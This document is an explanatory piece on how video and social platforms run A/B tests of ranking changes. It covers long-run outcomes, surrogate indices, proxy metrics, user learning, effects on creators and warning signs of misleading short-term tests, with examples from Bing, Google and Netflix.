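A platform can test a new ranking score on randomly chosen viewers, but it can seldom wait long enough to see the outcome it cares about most. Sigerson and colleagues report that large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts from three days to three months. Platforms often have to predict how a ranking change will affect the number of daily users six months later, using only seven days of data on clicks, likes and return visits.

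A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Name the long-run outcome, such as the number of days on which a person opens the app over the next six months.
2. Choose a few short-run measures that predicted this outcome in past tests, including at least one survey measure.
3. Set floors for the measures that must not fall far.
4. Write down the rule for launching.
5. Run the A/B test for whole weeks, because people behave differently at weekends, and apply the rule.
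6. After launch, keep a small holdback group on the old score for six to twelve months.

A team has to set its rule for judging a change before it sees the results, because with enough measures it can nearly always find one that improved. If a change does nothing, a team that tests 20 unrelated measures at the 5% level still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

Suppose a team launches a change if satisfied survey answers rise significantly and the 95% interval for watch time stays above a floor of −1%. In one test, watch time falls by 0.4% with a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. The worst plausible loss is 0.7%, so the change passes. In a second test, watch time falls by the same 0.4%, but the margin is 0.8 points. The loss could be 1.2%, so the team needs more data. If the team checked only whether watch time had fallen significantly, it would reject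 the change in the first test and accept it in the second, which favors small experiments.

A holdback group usually gets none of the changes launched while it exists, so comparing it with everyone else measures the combined effect of those changes. If ten launches each appeared to raise a metric by 0.1%, everyone else should be about 1% ahead of the holdback group. A gap of 0.4% would mean that the estimates from the launch tests were too high overall. Some overestimation is normal, because teams are more likely to launch changes whose estimates happened to come out high.

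### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a bug in an experiment on Bing that gave people very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were worse. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so a test judged by queries and revenue would have favoured the bug. (This was an accident, unlike the experiment in which Bing made its results worse on purpose.)

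Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show whether a change helped. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a rise may mean that people can't find what they want and a fall may mean that they gave up. The remaining metric, sessions per user, should rise if people are satisfied, and Bing made it a key part of its measure of success.

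Suppose 1,000 people each have 10 sessions a month and make 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If a bug worsens the results and raises queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000. If the bad results later cut sessions to 9 per person, the total falls to 19,800, below the original 20,000. A video app can similarly split minutes per person into visits per person and minutes per visit. A feed that makes people hunt for something good may lengthen each visit.

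A practical drawback of sessions per user is that running a test longer hardly narrows its margin of error. A longer test brings in more people, which narrows the margin for most measures, but with sessions per user the differences between people also grow faster than the average does. A team that needs more precision has to put more people into the test each day.

### Other ways a short test misleads

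Effects on return visits build slowly. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size, according to Sigerson and colleagues. If the gap to the final effect halves every month, about 15% of the effect appears after one week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months. A change that will eventually raise daily users by 0.5% would raise them by only 0.14% after two weeks, which most tests are too small to detect.

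Short tests also over-represent active users. A seven-day test includes everyone who visits daily but only about a quarter of those who visit once a month, and the occasional visitors may respond differently.

Some apparent effects are due to chance. Kohavi and colleagues show a test in which both groups received the same version, yet the measured effect started well below zero and climbed for four days, as if people were warming to a new feature. The estimate was returning to zero as data accumulated. When a change has no effect, the first day's estimate has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% range for the end of a three-week test.

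In another Bing experiment, extra code made pages slightly slower, and the servers recorded more clicks even though people hadn't clicked more. Browsers often cancel the message that records a click when the person moves to a new page, and the delay gave more of those messages time to arrive.

Earlier tests can bias later ones too. A bug gave one set of Bing users a very bad experience, and three months later their behaviour still hadn't fully recovered. Any new test that reused the same groups would have started with a difference between them. Assigning people to new groups for each test avoids this. The team can also compare the new groups using last week's data, and reassign people if the groups already differed.

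Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and they saw little point in extending tests that were clearly negative after two weeks. That is good advice for most changes, but it would have been wrong for YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos, which reduced watch time for weeks before increasing it. A team that can't run every test for long should save its long tests for changes to content quality, where reversals are more common.

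### Google's measurement of user learning

Even a long A/B test mixes people's reaction to the new feed with the way months of exposure have changed them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the two for ads on its search page. Google wanted to measure "ads blindness", a decline in people's tendency to click on ads.

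They found it practically impossible to estimate the immediate effect with a model and subtract it. Seasons and other updates could shift the immediate effect by more than the learning they hoped to detect. They changed the design of the experiment instead:

1. In a pre-period, both groups get the ordinary system, which checks that the groups are alike.
2. In the treatment period, often about three months, one group gets the new version.
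3. In a post-period, both groups get the same system again. Any remaining difference must come from what people learned during treatment.

This gives no results until the treatment ends, so Google added another group that also gets the new version but is made up of different people each day. They come from a large pool that otherwise sees the ordinary system. Comparing the two groups' behavior on the same day measures how much the long-exposed group has learned so far.

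The same design would work for clickbait. Suppose a platform relaxes its clickbait rules for some viewers and finds these invented rates after three months:

| Group | Feed today | CTR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Ordinary | 5.0% |
| Chosen for one day | More clickbait | 6.0% |
| Exposed for three months | More clickbait | 5.2% |

An ordinary A/B test compares the last row with the first and finds a small gain of 0.2 percentage points. The one-day group shows that clickbait initially adds 1.0 point, so viewers' learning has since removed 0.8. If the exposed viewers then returned to the ordinary feed and clicked on only 4.4% of impressions, the platform would know that they had come to distrust accurate thumbnails too.

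The method was used on search ads and needs an adjustment for a personalised feed, because the recommender learns as well as the viewer. After three months of clickbait, the two groups have different click histories, so the same system would show them different videos in the post-period. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* attributes part of a temporary campaign's lasting effect to this kind of learning, which shifted feeds from some categories to others. A platform could isolate the viewers' own learning by showing both groups identical lists on a small share of requests.

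Google applied its method to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same rate for all ten. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes these shifts to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on, judged by the ads' relevance and landing pages. A misleading thumbnail disappoints people after they click, as an ad with a poor landing page does, so viewers probably learn from it too, but this is an analogy and not a result about video.

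Google changed how it shows search ads because of these findings. In 2011 it altered the formula that ranks ads to put more emphasis on users' satisfaction after they click. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reports that this was good for both users and the business.

One objection is that Google tracked cookies, which people delete, so the long-exposed group contained only cookies that had survived. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that ad quality reliably predicted the direction of the learning, and that there is no reason to expect cookie survival to produce that pattern. The more serious limitation is that each study took about three months and produced one data point, so Google had few with which to build a model that predicts learning from short-run measures.

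### Predicting the long run with a surrogate index

Most teams can't wait three months for every test, so they use a surrogate, a short-run measure chosen because it predicts the long-run outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction. They fit a model to historical data that contain both the short-run measures and the long-run outcome, use it to predict the outcome for each person in a new experiment, and compare the average predictions of the two groups. If the model is linear, this amounts to

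predicted long-run effect = sum of (coefficient × short-run effect)

Suppose that in past data each extra click per week goes with 0.1 more days of use over six months, and each extra minute of watch time per week goes with 0.06 more days. A new ranking score that adds 2 clicks and 10 minutes per week is then predicted to add 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 days of use over six months.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The experiment must assign people to groups fairly, which randomisation ensures. The relationship between the short-run measures and the outcome must be the same in the historical data as in the experiment, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. The key assumption, surrogacy, is that once a person's short-run measures are known, their group does not help predict their long-run outcome. This requires the change to affect the outcome only through the short-run measures.

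Clickbait violates the surrogacy assumption. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index that predicts purchases from clicks on informative advertisements. Those clicks predict purchases because interested people click, but a clickbait advertisement attracts clicks without creating interest.

Suppose that a click in the historical data brought five minutes of watching. An index based only on clicks would then value each click at 0.1 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.4 days. If a score that favors clickbait adds 2 clicks per week but reduces watch time by 8 minutes, the clicks-only index predicts a gain of 0.8 days, while an index that uses both clicks and minutes predicts 0.2 − 0.48, a loss of 0.28 days. The real loss might be a whole day if viewers also come to distrust the app, because distrust doesn't show up in clicks or minutes in the first week. Adding survey answers or very early exits to the index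 would probably bring its prediction closer to the real loss.

Surrogacy can also fail when something unobserved drives both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose viewers with plenty of free time watch 200 minutes a week and open the app on 150 days out of 180, while busy viewers watch 100 minutes and open it on 50 days. A model fitted to these people would predict one extra day for each extra minute of weekly viewing. If a new feed added 10 minutes to everyone's weekly viewing, the model would predict a gain of 10 days, even if nobody came back more often. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which short-term engagement rises and long-term retention falls.

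A permanent ranking change keeps affecting people after the test ends, so measurements from the first two weeks can't capture all of its effects.

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of records. They hid the long-run results for one site and predicted them from the first six quarters. The estimates were close to the real effects, and the standard errors for employment were 35% smaller. The evidence from online platforms is less reassuring. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which several methods based on observational data gave biased estimates of long-term effects and sometimes got the sign wrong. But two organisations at their workshop found that launch decisions based on an index of short-term results mostly agreed with decisions based on the long-run outcome.

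Those two findings are compatible, since an index can exaggerate every effect and still separate good changes from bad ones. But trusting the index's margin of error is dangerous. It is often much smaller than the margin for the long-run outcome would be, and it leaves out the risk that the surrogacy assumption is false.

Workshop participants generally preferred simple surrogates whose movements they could explain. They found it hard to improve on the short-run version of the outcome they wanted to predict, such as using days of use during the test to predict days of use over six months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a Netflix study, lists "clickbaitness" as one reason short-run and long-run effects differ, but concludes that being able to run more tests is worth the loss of reliability.

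### Choosing proxies from past experiments

A company with many completed experiments can find out which short-run effects were followed by long-run ones. Randomisation balances free time between the groups on average, which avoids the free-time problem. Simply plotting long-run effects against short-run effects and fitting a line can mislead, because chance differences between the groups affect both estimates. If one group happens to contain more keen viewers, its clicks and later visits will both be higher, so the two estimates will be correlated even when the change did nothing. Analysts can avoid this by splitting each experiment's participants at random, then measuring the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other.

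The best predictors of the long-run outcome tend to be hard to move. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, compared 70 measures across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system at Google. They calculated two figures for each measure:

- Sensitivity is the share of experiments in which the measure changed significantly.
- Agreement is the correlation, across experiments, between the measure's short-run effect and the long-run effect on daily active users.

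The more sensitive measures generally agreed less with the long-run outcome. The short-run count of daily users agreed best but was the least sensitive.

Zito and colleagues therefore looked for weighted sums of measures on the Pareto front of sensitivity and agreement. One method tries random weights and discards any combination that another beats on both sensitivity and agreement. A more directed method divides sensitivity into bands and finds the combination with the best agreement in each. People then choose a point on the front, much as they trade off clicks against satisfied minutes when setting ranking weights.

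In more than 500 later experiments, the chosen proxy changed significantly 8.5 times as often as the short-run count of daily users. When the long-run count changed significantly, the proxy had detected the change 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-run count. The proxy never moved significantly in the wrong direction, though such conflicts occurred in less than 1% of experiments in other analyses.

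These results are impressive, but "long-run" here means the last seven days of a 30-day experiment. If effects on daily users take a month to reach half their final size, the proxy is trained to predict an effect that is less than half complete. It could easily miss a slow loss of trust. Zito and colleagues advise checking a proxy against a long-term holdback that covers every launch based on it, and their company refits its proxies every five to six months.

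Netflix has a newer answer to the same trade-off. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, considers tests that measure both clicks, which react quickly, and plays, which matter more but are harder to move. His rule launches a change if this blend is significantly above zero:

blend = a × effect on clicks + (1 − a) × effect on plays

The weight a depends on the size of the test. In a small test, the measured effect on plays is mostly noise, so clicks are the better guide. In a very large test, the team can measure plays accurately and has little need for clicks. Using 15 past tests with 50 variants, Chou estimated that clicks should get all the weight below about 2 million people per group, 52% at 5 million, the typical size, and only about 10% at 25 million.

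Suppose a change raises clicks by 0.8% and lowers plays by 0.2%. With 5 million people per group, the blend is 0.52 × 0.8 − 0.48 × 0.2 = +0.32, which favours launching. With the same estimates and 25 million people per group, it falls to 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.10, which counts against launching. The sign changes because the larger test gives much stronger evidence that the fall in plays is real. Chou's simulations also show that larger tests can make a clicks-only rule worse. If a change raises clicks without raising plays, the rise in clicks is more likely to be significant in a larger test, so the change is more likely to launch.

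The weights are reliable only if the next change resembles past ones. Relaxing a clickbait rule may not, because it could raise clicks and lower plays, whereas most earlier changes moved both in the same direction. Such changes need a higher weight on plays or a separate minimum for plays. Plays are also a short-run measure, so the blend doesn't replace a holdback.

In *Long-term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026) build a surrogate index from many noisy measures and shrink their weights so that the model doesn't fit the noise. According to Sigerson and colleagues, Meta trains a model on past experiments to predict long-run changes for new ones. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), on inferring long-term effects from a collection of experiments, repeats the warning that relying on surrogacy where it doesn't hold can introduce bias.

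None of these methods guarantees that a proxy stays reliable once teams have to raise it. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave the example of activity after 7 days, which might be closely related to activity after 60 days in past tests. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, the 7-day figure will rise and the relationship will no longer hold. A proxy learned from notification tests may also be useless for ranking tests.

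### What a test on viewers can't see

A test that randomises viewers can't measure how creators respond to a new score, because both groups see the same uploads. Google's ads experiments had the same limitation, and Hohnhold and colleagues say that tests on users can't capture how advertisers or publishers react. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the long-running chronological-feed experiments also measured only viewers, so they can't show how ranking affected the people who post.

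Viewers affect each other too. If a new score shows Ann fewer of her friends' posts, she comments less, and her friends in the control group may then post less. If comments fell by 10% in the test group and by 3% in the control group, the test would show a loss of only about 7%.

The two groups may also share a recommender that learns from both groups' data. Training each group's recommender only on that group's data prevents this, but the version being tested then learns from much less data than it would after launch. Having less data can hide a benefit, as it did when Han and colleagues tested a thumbnail bandit.

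To see how creators respond to a clickbait penalty, a platform can apply it to the scores of a randomly chosen half of creators, whoever is watching. Several months later, raters who don't know which group a creator belongs to judge whether the new titles and thumbnails are accurate. The test has to last long enough for creators to notice what earns impressions.

Impressions would be a misleading outcome for this test because the two groups of creators compete for the same places. Suppose each group starts with 500 of every 1,000 impressions and the penalty moves 100 from one group to the other. The penalised creators then have 400 and the others 600, so the penalty seems to reduce a creator's impressions by a third. If the penalty applied to everyone, the total would still be 1,000. What creators choose to make is a better outcome, though unpenalised rivals may still influence it.

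A market-level test applies the new score to everyone in some countries or language areas and keeps the old score in others. Creators and viewers within a market then face the same rules, so the test includes the creators' response and most of the effects between viewers. Language areas often work better than countries, because many creators have audiences in several countries that share a language. To measure effects between friends, a platform can assign whole clusters of connected people to the same version.

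Testing by market is less precise than testing by viewer. Suppose a platform has 20 markets and assigns 10 to the new score. If the change in watch time over the test normally varies across markets with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the standard error is 2 × √(2 ÷ 10) = 0.9 points. The test could reliably detect only an effect larger than about 2.5 points, whereas a test on millions of viewers can detect a few hundredths of a point. Pairing similar markets would improve precision. Market-level tests still suit the few changes that might reshape what creators make, and they work best with outcomes that could move a lot, such as the share of misleading titles.

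### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely cause | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CTR up, watch time per click down | Titles and thumbnails promise more than the videos deliver, or the videos now attract less interested viewers | Compare watch time per impression, then survey the additional viewers |
| Minutes up, survey ratings down | The score favours long videos or impulsive viewing | Compare videos of similar length, and look at late-night use |
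| One page gains, the platform as a whole loses | The page keeps people who would have found something better elsewhere | Judge the change by the platform total, and check whether the score gives leaving any value |
| More activity per visit, fewer visits per person | People have to work harder to find what they want, as with the Bing bug | Measure whether people find what they came for, and extend the test |
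| Clicks up in only some browsers | The servers record more of the same clicks | Compare clicks with the number of videos that start playing |
| An early loss shrinks day by day | Usually noise | Wait for the planned end, then look at new users separately |
| Unrelated measures move, or the groups differ in size | An earlier test has left its mark, or the assignment has a bug | Compare the groups before the test began, then assign people afresh |
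| CTR gain fades over several weeks | The novelty has worn off, or viewers have learned to distrust the thumbnails | Compare long-exposed viewers with people who see the new feed for one day |
| The proxy keeps rising, but the holdback shows no gain | Teams have learned to move the proxy without improving the outcome | Refit the proxy on recent long tests, and review the launches that raised it most |
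| Uploads become more sensational in both groups | Creators are responding to the score | Run a test on creators or whole markets |
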